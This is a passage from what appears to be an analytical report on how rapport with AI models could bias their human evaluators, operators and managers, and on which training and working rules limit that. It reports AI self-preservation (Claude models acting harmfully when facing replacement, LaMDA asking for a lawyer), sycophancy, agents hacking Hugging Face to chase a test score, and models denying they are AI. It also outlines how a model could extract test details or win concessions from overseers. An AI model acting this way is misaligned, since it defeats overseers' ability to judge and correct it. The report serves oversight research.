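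Evaluators can also concede information about the test, and they are especially exposed to rapport because their job involves long conversations. Some may build rapport on purpose. Police interviewers are friendly to get people to talk, and an evaluator might be friendly to a model to find out how it explains its choices. But this can affect the interviewer too. In the experiment with the stolen cheque, interviewers who smiled and nodded reported more rapport, even though the people they interviewed did not.

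### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of a tester becoming attached to a model began in autumn 2021, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine started checking the company's chatbot system LaMDA for hate speech and discriminatory language. During a conversation about religion, LaMDA began to talk about its rights and personhood, and Lemoine decided to press further (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*). In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he says he held these further conversations for his own "personal edification". LaMDA told him that it had a soul and was afraid of being turned off.

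Lemoine and a collaborator presented Google with evidence that LaMDA was sentient, which two senior staff investigated and rejected. He then went public, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and brought in a lawyer for LaMDA. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his later claim that LaMDA had asked for the lawyer and he had only made the introduction. Google put him on leave in June 2022, during which he wrote on his blog that he missed LaMDA. In July, Google dismissed him for breaking its employment and data security policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded" (*Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, Dawn, 2022).

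If Lemoine's account is right, he granted a request from a chatbot he was supposed to be testing, though Google's managers granted nothing. The company said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made claims like his. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of its AI ethics team, read a shortened version of his evidence and saw a computer program. These responses come close to a real stranger test, although Google was hardly a neutral judge and other staff may have had different conversations with LaMDA.

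It is also unclear how much Lemoine's attachment contributed. He was a priest as well as an engineer, and said he had reached his conclusion as a priest. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two people who rejected his claims, wrote in the *Economist* that June that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. So a person can be moved by a conversation with a model and still refuse to act on that feeling.

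None of this shows that LaMDA intended to win anyone over. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that it had said what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. That describes sycophancy well, but it is an equally good reason to doubt his own transcripts, since he did treat LaMDA like a person.

### The operator

Operators can give a model tools, access or unsupervised time. Gausen describes AI influence over people as a vulnerability that can contribute to other dangers, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. False stories, favours and small first requests could all influence an operator, but rapport built through friendly conversation probably sways her less than it would an evaluator. She may approve dozens of requests a day, nearly all harmless, and has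 little time to chat.

Unlike an evaluator, she also depends on the model for her work. If it is halfway through a job she needs by the evening, refusing its request delays that job. She may have worked with it for months, whereas the maintainer who refused the harmful code in July 2026 had no obligation to those strangers.

Liking a model would probably affect only some of an overseer's decisions. She would approve a routine request and refuse an outrageous one from any model, but liking could matter when a request is unusual and has a plausible explanation, because she has to decide how much to trust the explanation. A sycophantic model could also gain access without asking, by failing to object when she offers more than the job needs. These are inferences, since the experiments on compliance did not involve people running AI systems.

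### The manager

Managers can release a model, restrict it or keep it in service, so they have the most to concede. They may also have the least contact with it, so rapport often influences them through other people.

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The managers treated the users' reactions as evidence in the model's favour, when users may have liked it partly because it was sycophantic. Rapport could lead to the same mistake, although it is not the same as a good reaction to a chatbot.

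The testers were closer to the truth, so an evaluator's impressions are worth hearing even after weeks with the same model. This is particularly true of unfavourable impressions, because rapport would make the evaluator's view more favourable.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI's managers made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and three days after GPT-5's launch the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as writing that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

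The protest had other causes besides attachment. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment, for instance by treating the model as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as having built a creative business around it. Lai also argues that anger at losing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a campaign. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag may exaggerate their feelings or differ from other users.

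OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for bringing the model back. Some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason would apply to any model that people relied on. The second is a fair reason to keep selling a popular product, but it doesn't show whether the product is safe.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI retired it there on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could have been about 100,000 people. Some of them objected again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. However, OpenAI used feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users adjust how warm ChatGPT is.

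*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model intending it. Neither the protest over GPT-4o nor Lemoine's case shows intent. Users campaigned for a model they missed, and these accounts do not describe GPT-4o asking them to.

### Concessions for the model's own sake

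Some people think a model's interests could be a reason to treat it differently. Anthropic has adopted several policies partly for this reason. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not promise to act on models' stated preferences, but thinks they are worth considering when the burden is small.

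Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, the model said it would like to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a blog.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that the rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and model testing and research. The testing exemption matters for oversight because an evaluator may need to treat a model harshly to see how it responds.

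In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake. It does not claim that Claude can suffer. If Claude might be a moral patient, precautions that take little effort seem reasonable. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also gives a safety reason. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Presumably, a model is less likely to resist if it can state its objections and its weights will be preserved. Withdrawing old models is also a loss for researchers and for users who value them.

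Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this approach is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that controlling systems more capable than people will be hard enough without training them to think they might have rights. A model with that belief could see restrictions as unjust and act accordingly. He also argues that there is no evidence that AI is conscious today, and that consciousness may arise only in living things. Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

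Suleyman's most convincing argument is that an overseer should give little weight to Claude's expressions of uncertainty about itself, however much they move her. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, so Claude would probably make such remarks whether or not it had any experiences. The month-long trial of friendlier models also showed that belief in AI consciousness can grow without any new evidence. But the argument rules out only one kind of evidence. It doesn't show that Claude has no interests, and the case for precautions that are easy to take doesn't have to rest on anything Claude says.

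The argument about control is harder to judge. Suleyman describes how roughly 1,200 AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. That belief might well have made them more dangerous, but by his own account they were trying to get a better score on a test, so agents can be dangerous without any belief about their rights. Anthropic's tests can also be interpreted in two ways. Models that resist replacement might resist less if they had a way to object, or they might resist because training taught them to value their own survival. Researchers could investigate this by training otherwise identical models with and without the passages about welfare and comparing how they respond to replacement.

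A decision to protect a model for its own sake can still pass the stranger test. Someone who had never talked to Claude could defend keeping the weights of every released model, because the policy covers them all and the reasons for it are public. It is less clear whether the treatment of Opus 3 passes. The Decoder reports that the model's popularity made it a natural candidate for an exception to the usual practice of shutting older models down entirely, and that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models. Suleyman quotes the company's praise for the model's "authenticity, honesty, and emotional sensitivity". Popularity and these traits may be good reasons to keep a model available to people who value it, but they are weaker reasons to grant its wishes, because a model that everyone found dull could have interests that mattered just as much.

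### What raises or lowers the risk

Four conditions probably affect how far rapport can sway an overseer. Researchers have tested parts of the first three, but mostly by measuring what models say or how users feel.

| Condition | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across sessions | Most models tested became more sycophantic | Overseers concede more to a model with memory |
| Repeated contact with one person | People felt better understood over time | Familiar overseers become more lenient or reveal more |
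| Knowledge of the person | Two models mirrored people's politics more when they could infer them | A model that knows its overseer wins more concessions |
| Discretion in the decision | Not in these studies of AI | Liking matters most where the rules leave room for judgement |

Switching off a model's memory may not stop a person from feeling closer to it. In the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. The AI kept no record of earlier conversations, but people who talked to the agreeable or neutral version felt slightly better understood as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable version.

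People were also more willing to act on the agreeable version's advice, but this willingness did not grow over the three weeks, even though closeness did. That is mildly reassuring about long contact. Intending to follow personal advice is still very different from deciding to grant a model access or pass it on a test.

Information about an overseer may help a model only if the information is accurate. When Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain political topics, the explanations reflected a student's views more closely only if the model had worked those views out correctly. The difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An evaluator who has talked to a model for weeks has probably revealed many of her views, including what she counts as a serious failure. The model could then describe its own behaviour in a way she finds reasonable, and because it would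 be using her own terms, she might not notice.

The evaluator's discretion may matter more than any of these. Liking the model is unlikely to change whether she records that it opened the file, but it could change whether she calls this "minor" or "serious". The closest evidence on how familiarity affects such decisions comes from auditors, who also make difficult judgements about clients they may have known for years.

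## Do training and warnings help people resist?

An organisation worried about its overseers can train them or change the rules they work under. Training is easier to arrange, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people. Nearly all of these tests concern social engineering, the security industry's term for manipulating people into helping an attacker. Participants had to resist a stranger with a false story, so the results are more relevant to pretexting than to rapport.

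### Keys, phone calls and emails

Jan-Willem Bullée and his colleagues at the University of Twente tried three tricks on employees. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, in which 31 people visited the offices of 118 university staff and asked for their office keys. The researchers had already told a randomly chosen group of the staff about the dangers of such requests, how to recognise them and what to do. In this group, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Half of the visitors also used authority to back up the request, which made no clear difference.

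That is a large effect for a small amount of information, but more than a third of the people who had learned about this kind of trick still gave a stranger their key.

For the second trick, tested by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, four students phoned 48 researchers, from doctoral candidates to associate professors. The caller said that the researcher's computer was sending out spam, mentioned having already helped three people that morning, and asked the researcher to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

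| When the researcher received the leaflet | Followed the caller's instructions |
|---|---|
| Never, or could not remember it | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The leaflet seems to have worked for a week and then stopped, although the groups were tiny. Bullée and colleagues found that the one-week group differed significantly from each of the other two, but their method is unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test is better suited to small groups. For each comparison, it gives about a 6% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

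The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as uninformed. People who remember a warning may be more careful in general, so this could make the leaflet look more effective than it was. But that can't explain the poor result after two weeks, because those 11 people all remembered the leaflet about phone scams, and six of them still ran a stranger's program.

The third trick was a phishing email, a message made to look trustworthy so that the recipient gives away information or clicks a link. *Experimental social engineering*, Bullée's (2017) doctoral thesis, brings all three experiments together, with larger samples for the first two.

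| Trick | Staff | Complied without training | Complied with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor asks for the office key | 162 | 59% | 37% |
| Caller asks them to run a program | 92 | 40% | 17% |
| Email asks for personal information, generic opening | 593 in both email groups | 19% | Not tested |
| Email asks for personal information, personalised opening | | 29% | Not tested |

*Spear phishing in organisations explained* reports a test of emails that differed only in their opening words. A personalised opening raised compliance by about ten percentage points. People from cultures that are more accepting of unequal power were also more likely to comply. Age made no difference once the researchers accounted for how long people had worked for their employer. A model that has spent weeks with an operator can personalise a request far more thoroughly, for example by mentioning the job she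 is worried about.

Bullée's team also asked academics how they would respond to two of the tricks. As CREST reports, none said they would install the software, and only 3% said they would hand over their key. When people without training really faced these requests, 40% complied with the first and 59% with the second. Bullée suggests that this optimism can make people reject training because they think it is meant for somebody else. Evaluators who are proud of their scepticism may be especially prone to this.

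### A warning in the shopping street

The leaflet reached people days before anyone tried to trick them. A warning at the moment of the request should work better, because people have no time to forget it. Junger and colleagues (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, tested this on shoppers in a Dutch town. They asked each shopper for their email address, nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number and details of their online purchases. Some shoppers first answered questions meant to make them think about cybercrime (priming). Some received a warning against disclosing personal information.

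Neither made a significant difference, and there were even signs that the warning increased disclosure. Overall, 79.1% of people gave an email address and 43.5% gave the bank digits. Among those who shopped online, about 90% said what they had bought and where.

Perhaps a warning makes the person asking seem more honest, because people don't expect a con artist to recommend caution. This is a guess, but it would matter for overseers, because a model that reminds an evaluator not to tell it anything confidential might seem safe to talk to.

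*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 37 effect sizes from 19 studies with a total of 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. They worked better when they were more intensive or more narrowly focused. This could explain why a leaflet about one kind of scam helped more, at least for a week, than a general warning about personal information.

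*Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis from Twente, combined experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found a medium average effect (0.503, on a scale like Cohen's *d*). The biggest workplace trial found a much smaller effect.

### Training 20,000 healthcare workers

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each of them a fake phishing email once a month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

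Over the trial, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. With so many people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.06.

The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the organisation's holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

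Staff also had to take a yearly security course, with videos and quizzes about such tricks. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The course wasn't randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, but it shows no sign of a benefit that wears off over the year. Any benefit was either small to begin with or faded within weeks, as in the Twente phone calls.

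One reason for the small effect is that few people did the training. Only people who clicked saw it, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed just 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise, which asked questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of clicking in future than people who saw such an exercise without finishing it. The exercise itself may have caused some of this difference. Those who completed it may also have been more conscientious, but people who finished a page of plain advice did no better than those who closed it.

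Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by a Swiss team in which training did slightly reduce clicking, but no more than an email that threatened consequences for failing again. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people that someone could be trying to trick them, and they may learn little from the lesson itself.

### Results that seem more encouraging

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a test phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

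This is the closest thing to a contrary result, but every employee was in the programme, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. Less convincing emails in the later months could have produced the same decline.

Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and they credit the training. However, only 5.1% of the emails succeeded overall. Someone with a 5.1% chance of failing each time would get through five more emails without failing 77% of the time (0.949^5), even if they had learned nothing.

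A larger study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It analysed 17 rounds of test emails that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. Of the people who clicked in one round, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked.

Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting statistically for these lasting differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the page *raised* a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw the page, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

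The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, where the lesson should have helped most. People who engaged with the page were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that failing a test without consequences may embolden people. The page's design seemed to matter too. The increase largely disappeared with pages that drew attention to emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious emails, but it was slightly larger with pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. These comparisons weren't randomised, so they would need testing in a trial before they could guide the design of training.

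### Does it help to know that it is an AI?

Unlike the victims of these tricks, overseers know they are dealing with a model, but that knowledge doesn't seem to protect people much. Zhan's participants told a chatbot about their families, and Sabour's followed an AI adviser towards worse choices, though both groups knew they were talking to an AI. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as people on controversial topics, even with participants who knew their partner was artificial. In Tomaino's experiments, people who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less.

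Knowing this may still protect people against an AI that lies about being human, but it gives them no way to tell whether a claim about a log file is true.

People outside the oversight team often lack even that protection. The student who argued with Mythos 5's invented programmers didn't realise that an AI agent was behind them. In principle, he could have asked whether he was talking to an AI. AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, tested how models answer such questions. Researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, then put their questions to 17 text models and six speech models.

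When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so in only 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from close to 90% to below 5%. Some models also disclosed less often as a conversation went on, although length had no consistent effect overall.

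Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?* (2026). All eight hid that they were AIs when told to, and when the task rewarded it, seven claimed to be human without being told to.

Only 31% of people asked this question directly. Others asked indirectly, with questions such as "Are you married?" or a request for a cupcake recipe. People were much less direct in the dating scenarios, and AISI suggests they didn't want to offend a real match. An evaluator doesn't need to ask this question, but if rapport makes a question feel rude, she may put off asking a model she likes why it opened the file. She may also accept its first answer because a second question would sound like an accusation.

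### Practising against manipulation

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone may try to influence them. The Twente leaflet was a forewarning, and it helped briefly. Liu's quiz takers also received one, a message saying that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Claude still misled many of them, but everyone received the message, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it.

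Inoculation lets people practise resisting weakened examples of manipulation. The name comes from vaccines, since a small dose of persuasion is meant to prompt people to develop defences. An evaluator might chat with a model instructed to find out which session counts towards its evaluation, then read the transcript with a colleague and mark each point where she revealed something.

There is little evidence on whether active inoculation works against social engineering. In *Weaponize personnel against social engineering attacks via gamified active inoculation*, Kok (2021) applied it in a game modelled on an earlier one about fake news.

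More evidence supports role-play. In a dissertation at the University of Luxembourg, Chen compared two kinds of anti-phishing training, including role-play, with no training, then sent employees three test emails at work. Both trained groups reported more of the emails than the untrained group did, but only the role-play group became clearly more willing than the untrained group to seek support.

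No experiment seems to have tested inoculation against a conversational AI that is trying to build rapport. Liu's quiz came closest, though unintentionally. People who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer became warier of its later advice, but they had to know the right answer already. A training exercise could avoid that requirement by telling the evaluator afterwards exactly what the model had been trying to get.

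### A small team with good reasons to learn

Training should work better for a team of evaluators than for 20,000 healthcare workers. Evaluators would probably finish the training, because resisting influence is part of their job. There are few of them, so an organisation can give them the intensive, narrow training that Bullée and Junger found most effective. It could also schedule a session just before an important decision, since the benefit of the leaflet may have lasted only a week. A good course could therefore probably achieve more than the 1.7-point benefit in Ho's trial.

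Expertise protects people less reliably. The people who ran a stranger's program in the Twente phone calls were university researchers. In Yazan's experiment, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant. New employees may need the most help. In the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, they made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

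Even good training leaves a risk that adds up across a team, and a secret such as the date of the test is lost if just one person leaks it. Suppose that each of ten overseers independently has a 10% chance of making a particular concession. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If training cuts each person's risk by a tenth, to 9%, that chance falls only to 61%. If training halves each person's risk, it falls to 40%.

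Training could do more to get people to report what happened. Reporting is a specific action that people can rehearse, and both kinds of training in Chen's experiment increased it. If one operator reports an odd request, the rest of the team can look out for it. But people can report only what they notice, and sources in the Scharff experiments tended to underestimate what they had revealed. A course could teach evaluators to recognise when the other party makes a confident claim and waits for a "yes". Researchers have not yet tested whether people who learn this pattern can spot it during a pleasant conversation.

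More suspicion is not always better. The large phishing studies counted how often people fell for fake emails but not how often they ignored genuine ones. An operator who refuses every unusual request will stop some bad ones but also delay a lot of legitimate work. Her colleagues may then press her to be less strict, or start sending their requests to someone else.

Leniency is the hardest thing to train against. A phishing email is fake by design, so a trainer can show people what they missed. But when an evaluator calls an incident "minor" after three weeks of friendly work with a model, the model may not have said anything false or made any request she should have refused. Even if she knows that liking the model might influence her, she may be unable to tell whether it influenced this decision. None of these experiments trained people to judge someone they liked more fairly, so an organisation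 has no evidence that training would correct her judgement.

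## Which working rules limit what rapport can win?

If an evaluator can't tell whether liking a model has made her lenient, her organisation can arrange the work so that less depends on her judgment. It can move her to another model after a month, or have a colleague who has never talked to the model decide the verdict. Auditors, bank examiners and prison officers also deal regularly with the people they oversee, and their experience is the closest guide to which rules might help.

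### Auditors and their old universities

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them, which may warn readers of a problem. *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) used Chinese data to study auditors who had attended the same university as their client's executives. These auditors were more likely than others to give a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial distress. Their clients were also more likely to correct their profits downwards later, so better information probably doesn't fully explain the favourable opinions.

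*Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?* by He, Pittman and colleagues found a similar pattern for the directors who oversee a company's audit. If one of them had attended the auditor's university, a modified opinion was about 33% less likely. When connected auditors modified an opinion, they tended to choose a milder form, according to CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*. An evaluator does much the same if she records that a model opened the wrong file but calls it "minor".

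An auditor and an executive who attended the same university may never have met as students, so a shared university doesn't establish rapport. Money could also explain some of the leniency. Connected auditors earned higher fees, which CUHK Business School interprets as executives returning a favour. Companies that wanted an easy audit may also have looked for a connected auditor. Such ties don't always do harm. In a Korean study cited by He and colleagues, ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better accounting as well as higher fees.

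### Examiners inside banks

Some American bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned a confidential study, which found that these examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought a non-confrontational style helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. The study also described "excessive deference" to the banks. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in" (CU Times, 2014). Regulatory capture means that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

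This is testimony from insiders, and it doesn't single out rapport. Some of the people interviewed blamed the deference on a lack of seniority, training and confidence, which may lead a junior examiner to give way even to a banker she doesn't like.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) analysed 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, financial data and market data, then measured how far the examiner departed from the prediction. On-site examiners departed from it by 0.027 of a grade more than remote examiners, a gap equal to about 12% of the average departure. Examiners based at least 50 miles away departed from it by 0.033 of a grade less than those based nearer.

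Beyhaghi and colleagues think nearby examiners depart further because they learn things that outsiders can't. In support of this view, the on-site effect was concentrated among privately held banks, which publish less. Rapport should make ratings more lenient, whereas these departures could be lenient or harsh. However, unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded a rise in bad loans of 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. If the examiners had been acting on private good news, bad loans should have fallen, unless the lenient rating encouraged the bank to take more risks.

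### Favours between inmates and guards

Prison officers spend their working days with people who want things from them. In the 1950s, the sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a New Jersey prison and concluded that inmates corrupt the guards' authority. Glaser and Fry (1987) supported this with research in three California prisons, and dismissed the statistics behind a contrary study from New York as inappropriate. They say authority is corrupted when guards return favours and when they let inmates take over some of their duties. An operator may likewise leave more and more of her work to a model because it does it well, until she no longer knows enough to refuse its requests.

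Later studies drew on inmates' own accounts. *Crossing the Line* (Dial and Worley, 2008) used reports from 367 male inmates to study inappropriate relationships with female staff. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) used interviews to examine how some officers let skilled manipulators compromise them. Inmates may exaggerate their skill at manipulation, and research on relationships that went wrong can't show how many friendly ones did no harm.

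Fear and contraband also make prisons a poor test of what rapport can achieve alone. *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* points out that an officer who talks about her private life may give an inmate the means to threaten her family. If he threatens them, she may do what he asks out of fear, even if she doesn't like him.

An evaluator may have career reasons to be lenient even though a model can't pay her or offer her a job. For example, if she passed the model last month, failing it now would make her look careless. Rules that protect only against rapport wouldn't address this. Most of the evidence on working rules comes from situations where money or careers were at stake.

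### Rotating staff

The best field evidence on rotation comes from a multinational bank's lending division in Argentina. Each loan officer looked after several companies, recommended how much to lend them and rated the risk that they wouldn't repay. The bank's policy was to give each company a new officer after about three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared the officers' ratings with those other banks gave the same companies.

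Over the first two years, the officers' ratings grew more optimistic and became worse at predicting which companies would default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, the best rating, after adjusting for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when officers expected to hand over their companies, those rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

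Hertzberg and colleagues found that officers' career concerns explain the first two years better than growing fondness for their clients does. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies, presumably because the bad news reflected on her own work. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times greater, so she had good reason to report it before she left. Ratings also improved in the third year for companies that ended up keeping the same officer, so expecting a successor seems to have been enough.

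An organisation could give evaluators the same reason to be candid by announcing when a colleague will take over and review their earlier verdicts. This might work even for an evaluator who is lenient for reasons other than liking the model.

Rotation can also interrupt an exchange of favours. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this with a laboratory game that he published as a journal article in 2004. In each of 30 rounds, a "firm" could send an "official" up to nine units of play money, which tripled in value if she accepted. She then chose between two options:

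- The honest option gave the firm and the official 36 units each.
- The manipulated option gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three from every other participant.

Suppose the firm sent six units and paid a fee of two to do so. Both sides finished with 48 if the official chose the manipulated option, but she finished with 54 if she kept the money and chose the honest one. Returning the favour therefore cost her six units, so it made financial sense only if it brought her more bribes later.

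When the same pairs played every round, officials chose the manipulated option 43.3% of the time. When the pairs changed at random each round, they chose it 14.3% of the time, and the average bribe was 44% lower. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

The players were anonymous and could not chat, so the game tested repeated favours without any friendliness. The game is still relevant to a model that helps an operator every day, since people can feel obliged to return a favour from someone they don't like. In a later experiment, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation led officials to accept fewer bribes, although firms offered them just as often. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries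 returned favours less often when they played with strangers.

Real organisations rotate people far less often than every round. In June 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, urged the bank regulator FDIC to rotate some case managers. Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026) reports that two other regulators rotate theirs every five years. If capture can set in within three weeks, five years is much too long, and an organisation might need to rotate evaluators every few weeks.

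A successor must also be willing to disagree with the person she replaces. CUHK Business School describes research on Chinese audit firms, which change the auditor in charge of a client after five years. Auditors with ties to their predecessor were more likely to take over clients with complicated accounts. Such ties may make the handover easier, but Donghui Wu, one of the researchers, says a friendly successor may not examine the earlier work closely.

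Abbink warns that rotation also has drawbacks his game did not include, such as the need for training and lost familiarity with the work. These may be manageable, since the new officers' first ratings at the Argentine bank predicted defaults as well as their predecessors' last ones did. But the new officers had financial records, and their predecessors had just become more candid. An evaluator who inherits a model with only a few vague notes would probably do worse.

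When a bank moves a loan officer to new clients, the officer deals with different people, but an evaluator who changes projects may still work with the same model. She would bring her opinion of it to the new project, so an organisation should rotate evaluators between models as well as projects.

### Random assignment and back-checks

The strongest test of any of these rules took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a full audit cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

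Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which covered the cost of the work.
- Technicians made unannounced "back-checks", repeating a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
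- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one. The factories also cut their pollution by 28%, and Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to Duflo and colleagues.

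Rapport was probably not the main problem in Gujarat, since auditors had a clear financial reason to please the factories and spent only about three days a year at each one. The trial also tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much the back-checks achieved on their own.

Even so, back-checks, unlike training, can catch a wrong verdict whether the cause was money, laziness or fondness, so nobody has to work out why the evaluator was lenient. Suppose a colleague re-examines a random fifth of an evaluator's verdicts. One lenient verdict has an 80% chance of escaping review, but ten have only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of all escaping. A verdict that decides whether a company releases a model is too important to leave to random checks, so a colleague should always review it.

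The colleague also has to recognise leniency. She can't measure whether opening a file was "minor" or "serious" the way a technician can remeasure a factory's smoke.

Random assignment addresses a different risk. A team that wants to release its model might ask for the evaluator who gets on best with the model. If the organisation assigns evaluators at random, the team can't choose one.

### Letting someone else decide

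The Argentine loan officers had an incentive to hide bad news because they managed the companies they rated. A new officer could report a problem in her first six months without harming her career, because nobody blamed her for it. Hertzberg and colleagues argue that rotation worked by briefly separating the job of rating a company from the job of managing it.

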